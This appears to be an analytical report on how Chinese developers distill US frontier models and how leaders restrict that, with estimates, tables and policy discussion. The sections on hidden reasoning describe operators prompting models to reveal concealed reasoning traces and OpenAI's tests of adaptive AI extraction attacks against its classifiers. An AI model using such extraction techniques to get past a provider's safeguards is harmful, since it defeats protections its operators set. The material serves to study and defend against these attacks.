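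Anthropic's report gives the agencies little support. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, which was distillation, and the only attempt on Fable described in the report was by Z.AI. Z.AI wanted Fable's cybersecurity skills, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The requests Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus. But the agencies could have learned of traffic that Anthropic missed. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it will not share their requests with model developers.

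*Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 calls itself Claude 15% of the time, but this does not show which model was the teacher. It would fit training on Opus, which Moonshot had been using for months, at least as well as training on Fable 5.

The timing also weakens the claim that Kimi K3 is a copy of Fable 5. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it came within three points of Fable 5. If Kimi K3's developers had little time to learn from Fable 5, nearly all of that performance came from elsewhere. The LessWrong essay suggests size, since Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters may put it alongside a large Opus model. The comment disputes this, estimating that Opus 4.8 uses about 650 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as Kimi K3. If that guess is right, size explains less of Kimi K3's success, and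 its training methods and data explain more. The data could include a lot of distillation from Opus.

### Which models taught R1 and V3?

The agencies list 12 teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This list is harder to reconcile with the dates, because most of these models did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. But DeepSeek later updated both, and released several versions of V3. The table shows when the listed teachers first became available to DeepSeek.

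| DeepSeek model | Released | Listed teachers that had come out since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Updated R1 | May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI has not used those names. The agencies probably meant small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Some of the other pairs were released very close together. Claude Sonnet 4 came out six days before the updated R1, and GPT-5 came out two weeks before V3.1.

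If "R1" and "V3" refer to all versions of those models, DeepSeek could have distilled from every model on the list. But the agencies date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say or some of the models don't belong on the list.

The list does not include o1, which is its most notable omission for the original R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining its hidden reasoning traces, as Interconnects recalls, and o1 was their obvious source. The only identifiable teachers on the list that existed in January 2025 were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. DeepSeek could have used them to write ordinary SFT examples, but not long reasoning traces like R1's. The list may be incomplete, but as published it does not support the claim that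 R1 learned to reason from o1.

The agencies' list for Moonshot also has an odd entry, GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI lets anyone download and use this open-weight model, so Moonshot had no need to extract anything from it covertly. These mistakes cast little doubt on whether the campaigns took place, because Anthropic has independently described several of them in more detail, but they are a reason to be cautious about the advisory's claims that particular data went into particular models.

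### A rough estimate of the saving

Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves, starting with DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Without distillation, these models would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to reach the same scores on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The gap between these results suggests that neither test is a good guide to a model's overall ability.

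Epoch AI therefore looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats six-fold as an upper limit on the saving. Epoch AI also looked at OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distills from its larger ones. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. Although the first comparison measures tokens and the second measures parameters, Epoch AI makes a weak guess that distillation gives a several-fold saving, but less than ten-fold.

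Astral Codex Ten estimates that a ten-fold gap in compute equals one to two years of progress, which lets us convert that guess into months. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a three-fold saving is worth about six to 11 months. A follower with a tenth of a leader's compute would still have a 3.3-fold gap to make up, worth another six to 13 months. On these figures, distillation would remove about half of the disadvantage. Kimi K3's measured lag was only 4.4 months, so something else, such as good engineering, replication of the leaders' methods or flattering benchmarks, would have to account for the rest of the difference. But the calculation combines two rough estimates, and a five-fold saving would leave a gap of only four to seven months, close to what analysts have measured.

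### What experiment would settle it?

The direct test that CNAS describes is to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. Outsiders cannot run this test, and CNAS expects the training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Two versions of the model would not be enough, because SFT and RL depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves 10% of a set of hard tasks:

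| Post-training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| SFT on a leader's outputs, no RL | 30% |
| RL, no SFT | 25% |
| SFT on a leader's outputs, then RL | 70% |
| SFT on an open-weight model's outputs, then RL | 62% |

The full recipe gains 60 percentage points. Without the leader's data or any SFT, the gain falls by 45 points, so one could attribute 75% of it to distillation. Leaving out RL instead reduces the gain by 40 points, so one could equally attribute 67% to RL. The two shares add up to 142% because each method makes the other more effective. Replacing the leader's outputs with an open-weight model's reduces the gain by only eight points, or 13%.

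Given results like these, the agencies could reasonably call distillation critical, and Lambert could reasonably say that followers would manage almost as well without Claude. The comparison with an open-weight teacher is the best measure of what a follower gains from access to a leader, because a company that lost this access would still use SFT. However, if the open-weight teacher had itself learned from a leader, the comparison would leave out that indirect benefit.

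Developers of fully open models, such as Ai2, could run this experiment at a smaller scale because they have all their own training data. They would need a closed leader's permission to train on its outputs, since the leaders' terms forbid using them to train competing models. Anthropic or OpenAI could run it with their own models as teachers and publish the scores. Results from a small student might not apply to a model as large as Kimi K3, because small models absorb less from a strong teacher. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with students of several sizes to see whether the benefit grows.

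## What happens when access to the leading models is restricted?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made their models much harder to distill, and by late November several outlets were reporting that Chinese developers had fallen behind schedule. It is hard to tell how much of the reported delay came from followers' dependence on the leading models, because the US government restricted the Chinese developers' use of overseas chips in the same month.

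### What each restriction takes away

Leaders restrict access in several ways, and each costs a follower something different.

| Restriction | What a follower loses | What it can still learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | The teacher's full working | Answers, summaries and an agent's visible actions |
| Bans by region | Ordinary accounts in its own name | Whatever it can get indirectly, at more cost and risk |
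| Identity checks | Cheap, anonymous accounts | The same |
| Detection of unusual use | Large volumes and steady supply | Small samples |
| Altered answers to suspected copiers | Confidence in the data it collects | Text of uncertain quality |
| Release to selected customers only | All of the model's outputs | Published scores, and proof that the model is possible |

Regional bans and identity checks did not stop the large campaigns against Claude. CNAS explains that detection is hard because cloud companies also sell the leaders' models, and each company sees only the requests sent to its own service. American companies are also unsure how much they may tell one another under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers can disclose about customers.

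OpenAI shares clues with other developers. It also acts against several thousand to several tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That OpenAI catches so many suggests that the people behind the accounts can easily open more.

Selective release is the most complete restriction. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to chosen organisations, so most followers could not train on the model's answers. They still learned that such a model was possible, and this kind of knowledge may have been more useful than technical hints after the release of o1. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a less powerful model, to the public. Selective release delays followers, but some of the same skills are likely to reach a public model within months.

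### How much is hidden reasoning worth?

OpenAI tested what a follower loses when it sees only summaries of a model's reasoning. A model of about GPT-6 Astra's level worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, giving one the summaries that customers see and the other the full reasoning traces. It finished both with a small amount of RL. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests, with the largest allowance of tokens for answering:

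| Student's training | ExploitBench | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, before RL | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| Full traces, before RL | 20.3% | 13.3% |
| Summaries, after RL | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Full traces, after RL | 36.0% | 38.4% |

Training on full traces was clearly better than training on summaries, but RL made up for much of the difference. On SEC-bench Pro, RL raised the score of the student trained on summaries from almost zero to more than twice that of the student trained on full traces without RL. A follower with enough chips for RL would therefore lose perhaps only eight to ten points on tests like these when a leader hides its reasoning.

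The result also depended on how long the students could reason. When OpenAI limited them to about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after RL, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps full traces teach a student to reason at length, which hurts its score when it has to stop early. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

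Summaries protect a model's reasoning only if nobody can prompt the model to reveal the full text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who got models to reproduce hidden reasoning without breaking any encryption. On two days in July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, though OpenAI did not say how many succeeded.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes the company's defences against attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained the models to recognise and refuse such requests, added classifiers that check both inputs and outputs, and tied each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. In OpenAI's own tests, six AI models tried to extract reasoning, adapting their approach as they went. They recovered reasoning from earlier questions 54.0% of the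 time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

If each of the 16,000 requests in July had been an attack of the first kind, about 8,600 would have succeeded against the old defences and 32 against the new ones, at the success rates in these tests. Real attackers may do better or worse than OpenAI's, and they have longer to practise. Anthropic reported a similar improvement on 12 October, saying new classifiers had cut the reasoning extracted through its own service to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the previous amount.

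### Antidistillation sampling

A leader could also let a follower keep collecting text but make that text poor training data. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to people they suspect of distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method for doing this to reasoning traces.

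A model often has several reasonable choices for its next token, and some of them would be worse than others as lessons for a student. Antidistillation sampling makes the bad lessons more likely. The leader does not have the follower's model, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy. The method has four steps:

1. The leader picks a set of tasks it wants to protect and calculates the gradient of the proxy's loss on them, which is the direction of change in the proxy's parameters that makes it worse at those tasks fastest.
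2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves the copy's parameters a small distance, ε, in that direction.
3. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, both copies of the proxy give a probability for every candidate. The difference measures how harmful each candidate would be as a lesson:

   harm = (ln(damaged copy's probability) − ln(original copy's probability)) / ε

4. The teacher chooses its token with a probability proportional to:

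   e^(ln(teacher's probability)/T + λ × harm)

T is the temperature, as before, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally.

SFT on a token changes the student's parameters to make that token more likely. The third step works because, if damaging the proxy made a token more likely, then training the proxy to make that token more likely will, to a first approximation, damage the proxy. The leader hopes that the follower's student will react as the proxy does.

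Suppose a teacher model is solving an arithmetic problem and its next word could be "subtract", "deduct" or "add", where either of the first two is correct. The numbers are invented and based on a temperature of 1.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Harm | Probability with λ = 1 | Probability with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 60% | −0.5 | 28% | 3% |
| deduct | 35% | +0.8 | 61% | 77% |
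| add | 5% | +1.0 | 11% | 20% |

With λ at 1, the defence mostly swaps one correct word for another, which a customer would hardly notice. But it also doubles the chance of a mistake, and with λ at 3 that chance is quadruple the original. A stronger defence therefore makes the teacher's answers worse for customers as well as less useful as training data. The damage is smaller where the teacher is almost certain of the next token, because a modest value for harm can't outweigh a probability close to 100%.

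Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, using a 7B teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, a 3B Qwen proxy and a 3B Llama student. They compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes its text less useful. For the same loss of teacher accuracy, students trained on the altered traces did much worse than those trained on the high-temperature traces. The proxy and the student came from different companies, so the harm seems to transfer between models. But these were small models tested on problems that a program can check, and a leading developer selling a model for difficult professional work would be reluctant to give up any accuracy.

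It is unclear how well such a defence would work against a large follower. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the data they collect, partly to detect countermeasures. A follower that compares several teachers, as the OpenThoughts researchers did, would notice that one had become worse, even if it didn't know why. RL might also repair some of the damage, as it did for the student that OpenAI trained on summaries, though missing and misleading information may not be equally easy to overcome.

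### What slowed the followers in late 2026?

The main evidence that restrictions are working is a Reuters story of 26 November, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The source said Z.AI had then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but that the new American chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

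The chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips and adds that operators already providing such access have 90 days to get authorisation. Some existing arrangements could therefore continue until mid-February 2027.

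Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its chips and prefers overseas suppliers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). If it lost access to overseas chips entirely, it would expect the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027, rather than in January as Moonshot's recent schedule would suggest. Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

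The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow to nine months, from roughly three to six, if they lost access to distillation completely. This estimate, which covers only the loss of distillation, is weaker evidence than the claims about Z.AI and Moonshot because the article does not say who saw it.

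| Delay | Cause given | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Safeguards against distillation, in part | Happened | The Business Times |
| GLM-5.5 slips from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | Chip rule | Possible | The Business Times |
| Moonshot's release interval doubles, and Kimi K4 slips to mid-2027 | Loss of overseas computing | Expected if access ends entirely | Faisal |
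| DeepSeek's lag grows to nine months | Loss of distillation | Estimated if access ends entirely | The News International |

Only the first of these delays has happened. The chip rule came too late to explain much of it, since a model due in November should have been almost finished by the 19th. OpenAI's strongest defences also came too late, because GPT-6.2 Astra was released on 17 November. If safeguards did delay GLM-5.5, the likely causes are Anthropic's October classifiers and the summer's account closures. By then they could have caused a delay of a month or two, and other problems, which the source did not name, caused part of it.

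Retellings have mixed up these causes. Faisal blames chip curbs for GLM-5.5's delay in a headline, while The News International blames safeguards for the delay so far and leaves out the word "partly". The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the chip rule and the leading developers' crackdown as a combined attack on methods the companies had long relied on.

The chip rule should mainly delay new base models and long RL runs, while safeguards should mainly delay new skills added in post-training. A follower needs the most chips for pre-training. If it used 750 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, to train a model that uses 65 billion parameters per token (the rough guess for Kimi K3 mentioned earlier) on the 28.5 trillion tokens that Z.AI used for GLM-5, the run would take about 14 months. On the same chips, SFT on a few billion distilled tokens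 would take hours.

Z.AI's releases are consistent with this, though they prove little. GLM-5.5, a much larger model, is late. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 can match models three or four times its size. If safeguards had made post-training nearly impossible, an improved model would have been unlikely at that point.

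Restrictions on chips and on model access reinforce each other. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. A follower that can't get a leader's examples also needs more of its own compute to produce replacements. The combined delay could therefore be longer than the sum of the two, and no published evidence shows exactly how much each restriction contributes.

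### Is nine months a plausible estimate?

The baseline of three to six months matches DeepSeek's technical paper on V4, which said the model trailed the frontier by about that much, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. But CAISI found V4 Pro roughly eight months behind. If DeepSeek's researchers underestimated the baseline, the increase they expected is more informative than the total.

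That increase of three to six months is equivalent to 1.3 to 3.2 times as much compute, at Astral Codex Ten's exchange rate of one to two years for a ten-fold gap in compute. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation gives a several-fold saving, so DeepSeek's researchers seem to value it a little less. Their estimate would make distillation important to DeepSeek, but it is hard to reconcile with the agencies' description of distillation as the "critical core" of the company's work.

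DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts more emphasis on chips. He said in July that Chinese AI trailed American AI by six to 18 months, mainly because of limited computing power rather than talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He has a motive to blame a lack of chips because his company needs them, but his upper estimate of 18 months doesn't flatter Chinese AI.

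### Why restrictions leak

If some leading developers restrict access to their models, followers can still learn from any good model that remains available. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that Chinese developers are rushing to distill Google's latest models. According to Radar Digital, one of Reuters' sources also said that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta. Moonshot had earlier disputed that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited its own architectural changes.

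Restricting access is a collective problem for the leaders, because a follower needs to reach only one of their models to learn from it. If each of three leaders had an 80% chance of keeping a determined follower out, and those chances were independent, the chance that all three would succeed would be about 51%. Each leader also has less reason to pay for strong defences if it expects another to leave a gap.

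Moving to Gemini probably sets a follower back somewhat in fields where Google trails the other leaders, but the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

Followers can also learn from one another. If one releases a model's weights, another can collect as many full reasoning traces from the model as its own chips allow, and can use on-policy distillation. People in the Chinese industry told AI Proem that they thought building on DeepSeek's open models, which they called "copying the homework", was more efficient than distillation.

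Second-hand distillation leaves a developer further behind the frontier. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when Moonshot announced it. In the invented lag budget, a follower with an open-weight base and a distilled starting set needed 19 weeks, which is also about 4.4 months. A developer that waited for Kimi K3 and then learned from it would therefore be almost nine months behind. Nvidia's Nemotron, which relies heavily on DeepSeek's models, was 14 months behind. Even if all the leaders blocked distillation completely, second-hand followers would still have a decent model to learn from for as long as some other follower could keep up without distilling.

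Restrictions also don't affect data that a follower already has. Alibaba's collection of Claude's answers from the summer of 2026 will remain useful for teaching a model the skills Claude had then, but it will help less and less in reaching the frontier as the frontier advances.

### Would a cut-off be only a temporary setback?

The technology blog Interconnected (a different publication from Lambert's Interconnects) argued in mid-2026 that Chinese laboratories would adapt if they lost access to the leading models. Its author had visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and concluded that they distill because China's undeveloped data industry does not supply them with good data. One team had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor. But the blog argued that demand would create better suppliers if access were cut off, because selling data is a low-margin business that is easy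 to enter and much easier than making advanced chips.

On this account, losing access would hurt independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI most. Labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business, such as ByteDance's videos or Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. The author therefore expected selective release of Mythos or Fable to change little.

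The division between the two groups now looks less clear. Interconnected supported it partly by pointing out that Anthropic had not accused any large technology company, but Anthropic has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi. Videos and device records are also of little use for teaching a model to repair software. Large companies can still more easily afford to replace a teacher model, so the prediction about who would suffer most may be right for a different reason.

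Restricting access could still set followers back repeatedly, even if each setback is temporary. Lambert points out that a teacher model helps most when a follower enters a new field. Data suppliers will eventually fill the gap for programming, but by then the leaders may have moved on to biology or physics, where followers would again start without a teacher.

The size of that recurring delay depends on how often the leaders enter new fields. In the lag budget, a distilled starting set saved five weeks. If a cut-off added five weeks in each new field, a follower that worked on several fields at once would stay five weeks further behind in new skills, but its lag wouldn't grow every year. The lag would grow only if the follower had to take on new fields one at a time and the leaders opened them faster than it could finish. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six extra months is much longer than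 five weeks, but it doesn't indicate whether the researchers expected the gap to shrink again.

Restriction may still be worthwhile for a leader that wants to stay ahead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list several ways Chinese models draw on American resources, including smuggled chips, bought RL environments and returning researchers. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. The shift to Gemini suggests that fixing it will require action by more than two companies.

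### The cost to everyone else

Anthropic says its new classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Extraction attempts are probably rare too, so most blocked requests could still be legitimate. If one request in 10,000 is an attempt, and a classifier catches 99% of attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, about ten out of every 11 blocked requests would be legitimate. Anthropic also charges for requests it blocks, which it acknowledges as a drawback. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November document gives no rate of wrongful blocking.

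OpenAI's defences also create work for developers who have done nothing suspicious. Programs that run agents often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool output. With the new models, changing an earlier part of a conversation makes the API discard the hidden reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, so the customer pays more, waits longer and may get a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without editing it, or to use its own tool for compressing conversations.

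Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to supervise an agent. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them to see when an agent is going wrong. O'Shei says the reasoning is not completely reliable but is often the first sign of trouble, and without it customers might not notice a problem until the agent has deleted something. OpenAI can still monitor the full traces, but it does not know what each customer wanted the agent to do.

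Altered answers could harm innocent customers the most, because a customer whose request is blocked at least knows it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that each common method of eliciting reasoning for distillation also has benign uses. Independent testers seem especially likely to attract suspicion, since running a benchmark means sending thousands of similar, difficult questions from one account. If a leader secretly gave a tester worse answers, the leader's model would score too low and followers would appear closer than they are.

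Researchers also have to consider the leading developers' terms of use. OpenAI's revised policy, also effective from 20 November, forbids using its models to write training data or tasks, grade outputs or select data for a model that would replace OpenAI's own. This would cover much of what a university group might do to study distillation, if OpenAI regarded the resulting model as a substitute.

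Lambert has criticised the term "distillation attack", which Anthropic used in February. The term conflates a standard training method with the fraud that some companies used to get their data. Ai2 distilled other models to build Olmo 3, and OpenAI has sold tools for distilling its own models. In its February report, Anthropic objected to fake accounts, hidden identities and broken terms of service. A law could ban those practices without restricting ordinary research, but a ban on "distillation" might restrict it. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) says American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit.

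### What the US government has done

In National Security and Technology Memorandum 4, issued on 23 April 2026, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. It promised that the government would share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the entities accountable. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to a cable seen by Reuters and described by Fudan University.

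A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised extraction. CNAS still described it as a proposal in June. On 20 November, OpenAI called for legislation to let the government identify and sanction foreign extractors, which suggests the bill had not become law by then.

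Existing powers are poorly suited to the problem. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a company by putting it on the Entity List, but the department does not currently count API answers as controlled exports. Listing a reseller would therefore damage its reputation without necessarily making it illegal for an American company to answer its requests. CNAS wants the president to close this gap with an emergency order banning AI services to named foreign companies. It also wants official guidance confirming that American companies can share warning signs of distillation, such as suspicious account details, without breaking antitrust or privacy law.

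## Can a follower overtake, and what if the leader slows down?

Restricting access slows a follower down, but the lag also depends on how fast the leaders improve and how much the follower can do alone. A simple equation shows how these interact, but only as an illustration, because nobody has measured two of its three quantities.

### A simple model of catching up

Suppose a leader's capability rises by g points a year on the ECI. A follower gains h points a year from its own work and gains more by copying the leader. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so assume that copying adds k points a year for every point of the gap:

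follower's yearly gain = h + k × gap

When the gap is small, copying adds little and the leader pulls away. When it is large, copying adds a lot and the follower closes in. The gap settles where both improve at the same speed, so that g = h + k × gap. Rearranging gives:

gap = (g − h) / k

Dividing the gap by g converts it into a lag in years.

The frontier has usually risen by 14 points a year, and Chinese models trailed it by an average of seven months from 2023 through 2025. At that rate, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8.2 points. If the follower could gain 7 points a year on its own, half the leader's rate, then k is 7 / 8.2, or about 0.86. The table changes one number at a time.

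| Change | Gap settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 points | 7 months |
| Leader slows to 10 points a year | 3.5 points | about 4 months |
| k halves to 0.43 | 16.3 points | 14 months |
| h rises to 16 points a year | Follower overtakes | None |

In the last case, the follower would catch up with the leader after about 21 months. It would then have nothing left to copy and would pull ahead by two points a year, unless the former leader began to copy it.

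The other changes would also take a long time to have their full effect. Twelve months after the leader slowed to 10 points a year, the gap would have shrunk from 8.2 points to 5.5, but the lag would have fallen only from 7 months to 6.6, because the leader would be taking longer to gain each point.

The equation leaves out that there are several leaders and that they advance in jumps. It also leaves out that h and k both depend on chips, so a chip shortage would reduce them together. Copying may not keep getting faster as the gap grows, since a student model can learn less from a teacher that is too far ahead. The equation also assumes that the follower can see the leader's best model, which is often untrue.

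### Does copying set a ceiling?

In the equation, copying stops helping once the gap reaches zero, so a follower whose h is below g can never take the lead. The usual argument for such a ceiling is that SFT trains a student model to reproduce its teacher's text, so a perfect student would only match its teacher, and real students do worse.

But a student can go further if its training also rewards something other than imitation. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem on 40% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, a follower that collects eight of them will get at least one correct solution 98% of the time. A student that learned to produce only the correct solutions would beat its teacher. SFT may not be enough, because removing wrong answers did not help in the OpenThoughts experiments. RL is more promising because it rewards the student for being right, whether or not the teacher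 could have solved the problem.

Lambert argues in Interconnects that a model distilled from another can overtake it. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus for a time, probably when Sonnet 3.5 came out, and Lambert attributes much of this to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. By the same reasoning, distillation would not necessarily keep Chinese models behind. Lambert still thinks a Chinese model is unlikely to pass the American frontier, and says it depends a lot on release times.

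The example shows that a student can pass its teacher, but Anthropic had advantages that followers lack. It owned both models, so it could use Opus's probabilities as well as its text and choose when to release each model. A follower gets only text from a closed model, and the leader keeps improving while the follower trains. Lambert adds that leading companies make training data with models they never release. Their own students therefore have better teachers than a follower's students.

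There is probably no fixed limit on what a distilled model can do, but distillation alone is unlikely to put a follower ahead. It can still bring a follower close enough to take the lead with an invention of its own. Epoch AI makes a similar point about catching up in general.

### What followers have invented

DeepSeek's best-known inventions save memory or compute. When a language model writes a token, it uses stored numbers for all the earlier tokens, and in a long conversation these fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compressed version of those numbers. If the compressed version is a tenth of the size, the same memory can hold ten times as many conversations. GRPO, the RL algorithm behind R1, makes a similar saving in training by dropping the second model that older methods trained to estimate the expected reward.

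Moonshot improved on Muon, an American optimizer. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training data. The researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed Muon and tested it on fairly small models. Moonshot adapted it for large ones and reported in 2025 that it needed about half as much compute as the usual optimizer to reach the same result. For Kimi K2, Moonshot also added a limit on attention scores, which could otherwise grow until training became unstable.

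*Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, September 2026) reported that analysts credited the narrowing gap to the efficiency of Chinese companies as well as to distillation. The size of this efficiency advantage is disputed. Lambert expects Chinese developers to be slightly more efficient out of necessity but calls the claim that they are far more efficient misleading. Astral Codex Ten likewise finds no strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, but the figure for o1 is speculative, and DeepSeek had the benefit of going second.

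DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, so the leaders benefit too. Some inventions even help the leaders more. Epoch AI cites the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with training compute. In the equation, a published invention raises g as well as h.

American companies do use Chinese work. In July, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers had recently launched several products built on Chinese open models. Cursor built its coding model on Kimi, and Nvidia has used DeepSeek's models to train Nemotron. *America First*, a newsletter essay on slowing AI development, goes further and claims that several Chinese techniques have become central to the architecture of American companies' models, but it doesn't name the techniques, and the leaders disclose too little for outsiders to check.

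### What could widen the gap?

In December 2026 the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) asked in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* why American models had pulled ahead again. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked 12th. Kimi had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised the index at the end of October to add harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private tests, so the revision explains some of the fall. 祁 thinks the new version may be exposing a gap that older benchmarks missed, which would fit CAISI's findings about DeepSeek V4 Pro.

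Compute is the most obvious reason the gap might widen. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper argues that a compute advantage also leads to an advantage in algorithms, because a company with more chips can run more experiments. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, so it has a reason to stress this. In April, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap had not changed much so far. It was unsure about the longer term because China may catch up in making chips.

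A leader can also widen the gap by keeping its best model private, so that followers can't copy it, and using that model to build the next one.

### Is AI speeding up the leaders' research?

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up a leader's research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

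METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

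METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

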